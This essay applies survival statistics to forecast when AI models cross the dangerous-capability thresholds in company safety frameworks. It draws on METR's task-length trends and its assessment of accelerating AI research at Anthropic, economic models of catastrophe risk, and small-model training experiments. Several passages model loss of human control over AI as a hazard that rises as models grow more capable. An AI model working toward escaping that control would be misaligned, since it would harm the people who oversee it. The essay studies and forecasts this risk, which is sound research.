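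With d = 4 and E = 28.4, the average hazard is 0.14 a year for each threshold, or one arrival in seven years. The 5% bound is 0.048, or one in 21 years, and the 95% bound is 0.27, or one in 3.7 years. These bounds differ by a factor of about six, compared with almost sixty for the single cyberattack under the same prior, because this estimate uses four onsets instead of one.

Leaving out the waits that haven't ended would more than triple the estimate. The four thresholds that models reached took a total of 8.5 years, so an estimate from those four alone would be 0.47 a year.

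We can also use the pooled rate to forecast when the five of the thirteen thresholds that have not yet arrived will do so. The chance that none of m such thresholds arrives within s years is (E/(E+ms))^d. This gives a 48% chance that at least one of the five arrives within a year, and a 13% chance for any particular one.

These numbers apply to the kinds of thresholds that companies listed, which are not a random sample of dangerous abilities. Anthropic focused on the sources of catastrophe it thought "most likely to arise first". A dangerous ability that nobody thought of in 2023, or that everyone considered remote, probably has a hazard below 0.14.

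Anthropic also forecast in 2023 that the level 3 requirements would become relevant "in the next year or two", and they did after 20 months. The company had no arrivals to count yet, so it must have based its forecast on how fast its models were improving.

### Precaution and expectation

When the company made its announcement in each of the four cases, it had not concluded that a model it was releasing had definitely crossed the threshold.

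Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its level 3 safeguards against misuse for weapons, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy requires the stricter safeguards unless it can establish that a model is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic also wanted to try the safeguards before they became necessary, and it left open the possibility of removing them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started preparing them even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them.

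OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) followed eight weeks later. It covers a model that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI treated the model as High for biology and chemistry as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI gave the same reason for its decision on GPT-5's reasoning model. In February 2026, it was just as cautious with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity.

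Someone who accepts only a definite finding could therefore count no arrivals. The waits then add up to 32 threshold-years, and the log-uniform prior no longer gives a usable posterior unless the hazard has a floor. Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant rule, which amounts to a uniform prior, still gives an upper bound of 0.093 a year, about a third of the 0.27 above, even though the models and announcements are the same. The estimate of 0.14 is best read as the rate at which companies decide that they should act.

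That may be the more useful rate for preparing safeguards. The events it counts come before the ability itself by an unknown amount of time, partly by design. In 2023 Anthropic set its tests to trigger early, with a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. A sixfold buffer would last about ten months if effective compute grew ninefold a year, the normal pace in an illustration from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it did not think the science of testing was mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

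The fourth arrival, autonomous AI research, depends on a forecast. Anthropic's current policy gives two ways to meet this threshold. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company could "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. At twice the rate, one year would bring two years of normal progress, so the ninefold growth in the illustration would become 81-fold.

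On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In the filing, which Zinner quotes, the company attributed this decision to its general pace of progress and its expectations for later models, not to its observations of current ones. A day earlier Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the earlier statement is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is going.

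The doubling may have begun some months earlier. METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and calculated that the company's private figures implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. It thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) covers an independent analysis from 5 November, according to which Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't check the part of the decision that depends on them.

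Moving this onset back to July would change the pooled estimate by only about 1%. Reaching this threshold can also change the hazard of all the others, which matters more. Anthropic warns in its policy that automated AI research could make every other threat on its list develop very quickly. If the hazard doubled from now on, the chance of at least one further arrival within a year would rise from 48% to 70%, and it would have been impossible to infer that change from the four arrivals that came before it.

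### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy by July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was the third version in sixteen months. Some of the changes affect what counts as an arrival.

Four of the thirteen waits ended because a company dropped the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic changed self-replication from a threshold to a checkpoint, which triggers more testing but doesn't automatically require stricter safeguards. It had decided that the ability, at the level it first considered, did not need level 3 protection. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. The calculation treats these four as ordinary censored waits, which is correct only if the decision to drop a threshold had nothing to do with how close models were to crossing it. If models had crossed all four the day after the companies dropped them,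 there would be eight arrivals and the estimate would double to 0.28 a year.

Anthropic also changed the burden of proof. In 2023, the stricter safeguards applied only after a model passed tests specified in advance. Since October 2024, Anthropic has had to show that a model is far enough below a threshold to go without them, so a model can count as an arrival because nobody can show this. Both of Anthropic's arrivals came after this change and might have come later under the old rule.

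The threshold for AI research has changed the most. It began as a guess about what a thief could do with a stolen model. In October 2024, Anthropic made it a formal threshold for speeding up AI development. It split the threshold into two levels in March 2025 and revised the definition in April and July 2026. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up progress but other causes slow it down by as much. Anthropic admitted at the time that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and declared it met four months later.

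An important ability can also arrive without adding to the count if no threshold covers it. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found more than 10,000 previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems. Anthropic's current thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, and there is no separate threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI left the discovery of vulnerabilities out of its 2023 definitions, reasoning that the harm comes from turning one into a working attack.

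### Arrivals that come together

The pooled likelihood multiplies the thirteen contributions, which assumes that the waits are independent, but the first two arrivals suggest that they aren't. In May 2025 OpenAI's models had not yet reached its threshold for weapons, and at a hazard of 0.14 a year there was only a 2% chance that they would within the next eight weeks. They did reach it in that time, probably because both companies' models had gained much the same knowledge of biology at about the same time. Choosing the closest pair of arrivals after the fact exaggerates the coincidence, but a common cause is plausible even without that evidence.

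One model can also cross several thresholds at once. OpenAI warned in 2023 that its categories were likely to interact. Skill at programming, for example, helps with both cyberattacks and AI research. Three thresholds crossed by the same release provide little more information about the hazard than one. Suppose the four arrivals reflect two independent advances, one in biology and one in programming. If we keep the posterior's average at 0.14 but widen its spread to match two arrivals, its bounds become 0.025 and 0.33, a factor of 13 apart instead of 6.

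The next table repeats the calculation with other ways of counting.

| What counts | Arrivals | Threshold-years | 5% bound | Average | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All thirteen thresholds, as above | 4 | 28.4 | 0.048 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| The two weapons arrivals merged into one | 3 | 26.8 | 0.031 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| AI research not yet reached | 3 | 28.5 | 0.029 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Only the lower levels (Anthropic's level 3, OpenAI's High) | 3 | 10.8 | 0.076 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
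| Google DeepMind's seven added, none reached | 4 | 46.3 | 0.030 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Google DeepMind's seven added, three reached after 18 months | 7 | 43.1 | 0.076 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The averages range from 0.09 to 0.28 depending on what is counted, so that choice matters about as much as the statistical uncertainty. Adding one missed arrival to the main count would raise the average from 0.14 to about 0.18.

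The fourth row shows a further problem, that the thresholds differ in difficulty. The six lower ones had three arrivals in 10.8 threshold-years, while the seven higher ones had one in 17.6. This is only weak evidence that the hazards differ, because even with a shared hazard the lower group would get at least three of the four arrivals about one time in six. But the higher thresholds are harder by definition, and a model can't be Critical in a category before it is High. Four of the five thresholds that remain are higher ones. Estimating the two groups separately lowers the chance of another arrival within a year from 48% to 38%. The pooled forecast is too high because the easier thresholds are reached first, which leaves mostly harder ones.

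### An onset between two dates

Since companies act on suspicion, it is more honest to put an onset between two dates than on one. If models acquired an ability at some point between a and b years after the clock started, the likelihood has the same form as for a stork that arrived between a survey and a photograph:

(e^(−λa) − e^(−λb)) / (1 − e^(−λT))

Anthropic named the threshold in advance, so we can drop the correction for truncation, and the likelihood's denominator becomes 1. The best-fitting hazard is then ln(b/a)/(b−a). Under the log-uniform prior, the unnormalized posterior integrates to ln(b/a), which is finite, so we don't need to set a lower or upper limit on the hazard.

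For Anthropic's biology threshold, we count time from 19 September 2023, when a model similar to Claude 2 had recently tested well below it. The lower limit, a, is 1.4 years, because Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 and judged that it did not need the level 3 safeguards. The upper limit, b, is harder to choose. It is 1.7 years if Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, or 3.2 years if we assume only that some model had crossed it by December 2026.

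| Assumed onset | Best-fitting hazard per year | 5% bound | 95% bound | Best fit if truncated in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly May 2025 | 0.60 | 0.031 | 1.8 | Zero |
| Between February and May 2025 | 0.64 | 0.033 | 1.9 | 0.06 |
| Between February 2025 and December 2026 | 0.45 | 0.023 | 1.5 | Zero |

Widening the interval from three months to almost two years changes the estimate little. A single wait gives so little information about the hazard that knowing its length only to within a factor of two adds little uncertainty. The last column is much more sensitive, because the onset falls near the midpoint of the window and a difference of a few weeks determines whether the best fit is zero.

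The lower limit, a, matters more than the upper one. It depends on the tests of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which could have missed the ability, since Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could truly establish an upper limit on what a model can do. If the earlier tests missed it too, a could be close to zero. We would then know only the latest date the ability could have arrived, as with the photograph of the stork, and the hazard would have no upper bound unless the prior set one.

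### A result that experts expected after 2030

There is direct evidence that an AI ability can exist for some time before anyone measures it. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk, 46 experts and 22 forecasters also predicted when AI would reach particular milestones. The median respondent expected that AI would not match the best of several teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments until after 2030.

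The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched a group of top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. A second achievement from the list, strong answers to long-form questions about biological risk, had probably happened too. Most experts had expected the achievements they were asked about to happen between 2030 and 2040.

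If an event has an even chance of happening within six years, a constant hazard implies about a 6% chance that it happens within six months. The result was therefore surprising, but not enough to refute the forecast on its own. Part of the experts' error was about the future, but part may have been about what the models could already do, because no one had yet given the leading models and the virologists the same test.

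The missed date matters because the experts had also estimated how much the capability would raise risk. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Taken literally, their answers implied that the risk had already risen fivefold. But they gave the 1.5% estimate when they believed AI was years from passing the test. Some might have concluded from an early pass that the test was easier than they had thought, and that passing it was less alarming. They also expected safeguards on AI models, together with mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, to bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

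Later evidence on whether AI helps novices is mixed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that, with AI help, people with little training in biology could perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks. Laboratory work may be different. In mid-2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of how access to language models affected novices' laboratory skills. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. The forecasters also said that the risk would be twice as high if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

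Both companies' thresholds concern real help towards a weapon, so the laboratory trial is closer to what they describe than the virology test is. If AI still gave novices little practical help in mid-2025, the onset came after the safeguards, and the third row of the biology table applies.

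## Task-length trends and repeated training runs

The calculations so far have used only whether and when an ability has arrived. Test scores also show how close models were to a threshold before they crossed it, and researchers who train many copies of a small model can observe the same ability arriving repeatedly. Either kind of evidence can help show whether a hazard stays constant, which a single arrival date cannot do.

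### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

The most widely discussed trend in AI ability comes from METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. When AI agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded.

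METR times professionals on most of the tasks and averages their successful attempts. Each model then tries every task six times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve that METR fits for each model as

ln(p/(1−p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the human time for a task and p is the model's chance of success. β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer, and for a given β, a more able model has a higher α. The model's task length is the value of t at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so log₂ t equals α/β. GPT-4's task length was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. The two models came out 29 months apart, so task length doubled about every six months.

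GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore did not have a 50% chance of success on every task in that range.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) recounts its finding from that year that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Task length grows about 3.3-fold a year at the slower pace and eightfold at the faster one. By May 2026 the tests were too easy for the best models, and METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains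 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the doubling time in the earlier plot was four months. It reports that the update added much longer tasks and that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

The doubling times are more reliable than the task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the task lengths changed much more. If the human times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, every model's task length would be off by a factor of 2.3. METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could still distort the doubling time.

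### From a trend to a date

Suppose the best models can now do 16-hour tasks, that task length doubles every four months, and that some dangerous ability requires a task length between 32 and 256 hours. The lower figure is one doubling away and the upper one is four, so the ability should arrive in between 4 and 16 months. In general, the wait is

doubling time × log₂(threshold / current task length)

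On the faster trend, a factor-of-eight uncertainty in the threshold makes the date uncertain by only a year. The doubling time matters more. At seven months per doubling, the ability would arrive in 7 to 28 months. If the estimate of the current task length were off by a factor of 2.3, the dates would move by about five months on the faster trend and eight on the slower one.

If the threshold is equally likely to fall in each of the three doublings between 32 and 256 hours, then on the faster trend the arrival is equally likely to come in each of the twelve months. The chance that it comes in the first month is one in twelve. If it has not come after six months, the chance that it comes in the next month is one in six, and if it has not come after eleven, it is certain to come in the twelfth. Each month without an arrival raises the hazard because it rules out the lower thresholds. Under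 a constant hazard of unknown size, a month without an arrival would lower the estimate of the hazard.

A forecaster who trusts the trend and one who trusts a constant hazard will therefore draw opposite conclusions from the fact that the ability has not yet arrived. Which of them is right depends on whether the ability arrives at some point on the trend.

### Test scores and dangerous abilities

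Unlike most real work, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a clear test of success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program checked the result. The November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

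*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's task-length trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from the trend are 33 times those found at OpenAI and 41 times those found at Google.

If the gap stayed fixed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work at OpenAI would reach any given task length about 20 months after the tests did. The trend would still be useful for forecasting once that delay was added. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated trend. If the gap keeps widening, the test results will be little help in predicting when models will be able to do the same work outside the test.

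The objection is weaker for some abilities than for others. METR saw similar exponential growth in other fields, though the task lengths were very different. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of ability improved faster once reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Hacking results can be checked more quickly than laboratory results, so METR's tasks are probably a better guide to cyberattacks than to biological weapons. The gap between the virology test and the laboratory trial in the previous section also supports this.

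Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps in task length are equal steps in ability. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, allowing a task's difficulty for AI to vary freely with the time it takes people. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They do not dispute that the length of tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially. But a forecaster who extends that trend assumes the next doubling will be about as hard as the last, and the doublings were unusually easy for models around GPT-4's level.

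### What one date can't show about a rising hazard

If models approach a threshold steadily, the hazard rises with time. The chance of no arrival by time t is e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the hazard summed over time up to t. For a constant hazard λ, H is λt.

Suppose an ability arrived after three years, and that someone had been watching for it, so no correction for truncation is needed. We can choose any shape for the hazard and then scale it up or down until it fits the date best. Write the hazard as a × g(t), where g is the shape and a is the scale, and let G(t) be the shape's total up to time t. The log-likelihood is

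ln a + ln g(t) − aG(t)

The slope of the log-likelihood in a is 1/a − G(t), which is zero when aG(t) = 1. The best fit therefore has a cumulative hazard of exactly 1 by year three, whatever the hazard's shape. The table shows what five shapes imply for year four, assuming the next ability has the same hazard as the first.

| Change in the hazard each year | Chance of arrival in year one | Chance by the end of year three | Chance of a comparable event in year four |
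|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 44% | 63% | 7% |
| None | 28% | 63% | 28% |
| Grows by half | 19% | 63% | 51% |
| Doubles | 13% | 63% | 68% |
| Quadruples | 5% | 63% | 95% |

All five make an arrival by the end of year three equally likely, but their forecasts for year four run from 7% to 95%.

The exact date fits the best doubling hazard 2.4 times as well as the best constant one. But the doubling hazard would have fitted better whatever the date had been, so this isn't evidence that the hazard rose. The ratio is x/(1 − e^(−x)), with x = t ln 2, which is above one for every positive t. Steeper hazards fit better still, and the best fit is a hazard that was zero until just before the event. Evidence about the hazard's shape has to come from something other than the date, as it came from the history of oxygen in the case of human intelligence.

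If we measure time in units of cumulative hazard, every hazard shape in the table becomes a constant rate of one. Choosing to measure time by a quantity such as computing power is therefore also a claim about how the hazard changes per calendar year.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

A trend can also show that the pace has changed. The previous section's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

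The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

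*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR guesses that AI's own contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and outsiders would have seen less of the change from released models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace, and that including internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

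If the hazards in the table depend on progress, and the pace of progress doubles at the end of year three, year four contains two years of progress at the old pace. The year-four probability rises from 28% to 49% under the constant hazard and from 68% to 97% under the doubling hazard. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up gives 35% to 63% under the constant hazard. Uncertainty about the hazard's shape still affects the forecast more than uncertainty about the speed-up.

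These figures apply only if the new pace stays constant. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers what happens if each gain in AI ability speeds up the next, and calculates that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

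### Models in which catastrophe becomes more likely

Some recent economic models build in a hazard that rises with AI's ability. They concern catastrophe, meaning a loss of human control over AI or a similar failure, rather than the arrival of an ability. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, writes the monthly hazard as

λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

F is the ability of the best model, on a scale where 0 means AI automates machine-learning engineering and 1 means it surpasses human scientists in every field. The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model of that ability in use, which accumulates for as long as the model is in use. The second term is the danger of training a more capable model, which depends on how much ability increases. S is the stock of safety knowledge. In the model, a year of safety research at the usual level cuts all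 later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been.

In the main scenario, companies race from 0 to 1 in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.39. Three quarters of this hazard falls in the last three months, when models are most capable and improve fastest. The next table compares it with a constant hazard with the same total.

| Hazard | Chance of catastrophe in the first 15 months | Chance in the last 3 months, if none so far | Chance over all 18 months |
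|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 69% | 21% | 75% |
| Gan's scenario | 29% | 65% | 75% |

In Gan's scenario, most of the danger is still ahead after fifteen quiet months. If the hazard were constant, those months would be reassuring, because most of the danger would have passed and because they would suggest that the hazard was lower than feared.

The model assumes the steep rise rather than deriving it. Gan chose the three-quarters share and split the hazard equally between using models and training new ones. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats 75% as the upper end of a range and repeats the analysis with 25%. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard.

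The models are more useful for showing how the hazard depends on what people do, which a hazard estimated from past dates cannot take into account. With the same formula and inputs, a shared rule that extended the 18 months to 69 would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4%. Slower development leaves more time to build safety knowledge, though it also means spending longer with each dangerous model. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the same hazard to two rival countries and finds that some rules that make the leading country's own AI safer raise the total risk, because the follower catches up when models are already very capable.

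### Thirty runs of the same recipe

Researchers can repeat the training of a small model, unlike the race to build dangerous AI. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines chance details of training such as the network's starting values. Each was a transformer, the usual design for language models, with two layers.

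Induction is the ability to continue a repeated passage by finding the earlier copy and predicting what came next. Howe dated its onset to when a model's advantage on repeated text passed a fixed level in two consecutive checks. All 30 models acquired it, after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps.

These onsets are much too close together for a constant hazard. Under a constant hazard, waits are exponential and their standard deviation equals their average, so some models should have acquired the ability within a few hundred steps and others only after 20,000. Even with the constant hazard that best fits the observed range, the chance that any one onset falls inside this range is 9.9%, and the chance that all 30 do is less than one in 10³⁰.

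Far fewer runs would have been enough to give evidence against a constant hazard. If all the waits have the same constant hazard, the chance that the longest is at most 1.31 times the shortest, as it was here, depends on the number of runs but not on the value of the hazard. That chance is 13% for two runs, 1.6% for three and 0.2% for four, but with only one run there is no ratio to calculate.

### How precision grows with the number of onsets

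If the hazard λ is constant, repeated onsets can also be used to estimate it. For n complete waits that add up to E, 2λE follows a chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. Dividing that distribution's 97.5% point by its 2.5% point gives the ratio of the upper end of a 95% interval for λ to the lower end.

| Number of onsets | Upper end of the 95% interval divided by the lower end |
|---|---|
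| 1 | 146 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 4 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1.5 |

The second onset narrows the range more than any later one. After about ten onsets, the ratio between the top and bottom of the 95% range is close to e^(3.92/√n), where n is the number of onsets, so halving the logarithm of that ratio takes four times as many onsets. The factor of almost sixty for the first AI-run cyberattack was for the middle 90%, a narrower range.

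Repeated training runs give a reliable estimate only if their onsets are independent and share one constant hazard. Howe's 30 onsets would give a constant hazard with an uncertainty of only about a factor of two. But if the onsets averaged about 6,500 steps, we would expect 37% of models to have the ability by step 3,000 under that hazard. None did, so the estimate would be wrong despite its small uncertainty.

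We can also make a prediction from the onsets without assuming any shape for their distribution. If a 31st model differs only in its seed, its onset is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 31, so the chance that it comes before or after all the others is 2 in 31, or about 6%.

### An earlier change as a warning

Howe also forecast each model's onset from a change inside the network. Before a model can do induction, part of it usually learns to look back at the symbol just before the current one. Howe raised an alarm when this change passed a fixed level. The ability followed 975 steps later in the median run, which is about 15% of the way through training. A rule based on the model's overall prediction error ranked the runs just as well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the ability as it arrived.

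Howe used 15 of the runs to derive an interval 300 steps wide that should contain the onset 90% of the time, and tested it on the other 15. Howe then fixed the rule before trying it on models with new settings. The last column below gives the lowest true success rate consistent with each result at the 5% level.

| Test | Onsets inside the interval | Lowest success rate not rejected |
|---|---|---|
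| Other seeds, same settings | 15 of 15 | 82% |
| Wider model, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 74% |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 61% |
| New learning rate, with a proportional rule | 5 of 5 | 55% |

Howe devised the proportional rule in the last row because a fixed delay of 975 steps would have failed when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was halved. That change made the delay between the alarm and the ability 2.3 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm came about 84% of the way to the onset regardless of the settings, so the onset should come at about 1.19 times the alarm time. Because Howe found this pattern in runs that had already finished, the five new runs are its only real test.

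The repaired rule is also much less precise. Its interval runs from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, a width of about 1,400 steps at the original settings. The 30 onsets at those settings spanned only 1,750 steps, so the alarm would hardly narrow the forecast for someone who had already seen them. The rule is more useful when the settings are new and nobody knows what range to expect.

An alarm must also not sound when the model will not acquire the ability. Howe trained models that could not acquire induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers, and the alarm never sounded. But in a language where looking back one symbol was useful in itself, it sounded in all ten models that could not acquire the ability. Howe then also required the model's behaviour to show an early improvement at the same check, which removed the false alarms. Because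 some models cannot acquire the ability, a run that ends without it is ambiguous. The wait may be censored, meaning that the run stopped too early and more training would have produced the ability, or the hazard may have been zero throughout.

### From small models to the largest ones

The onset of induction varied 1.3-fold across seeds but about threefold across the settings Howe tried. In a separate set of 466 runs on grokking, where a model memorises its training data and only much later learns the general rule, Howe's interventions moved the onset by up to a hundredfold. Howe's baseline, from earlier work by Aoyama and Wilcox, uses only the training settings to predict when induction appears, so it gives every seed the same date. Five series of public Pythia models, which shared the relevant settings, all acquired induction after about 2.1 billion tokens, or pieces of text.

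Repeated training runs could teach us only a limited amount about dangerous capabilities, even if companies could afford them. Training one large model thirty times with the same recipe would show how much the results vary by chance. But the date of a dangerous capability probably depends more on when a company changes the recipe, which those runs would not show.

Howe also lists obstacles to using the alarm on the most advanced models. The method needs a known earlier change inside the network, and for most worrying abilities nobody has found one. Companies train each of their largest models once, so they can't calibrate an interval on runs with other seeds or count false alarms on versions unable to acquire the ability. Howe tested only one ability, and the largest public models in the study had about a billion parameters, far fewer than current systems. Howe considers a collection of deliberately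 blocked models the most practical thing for companies to copy, since they could make one for a particular ability by removing the training data it depends on.
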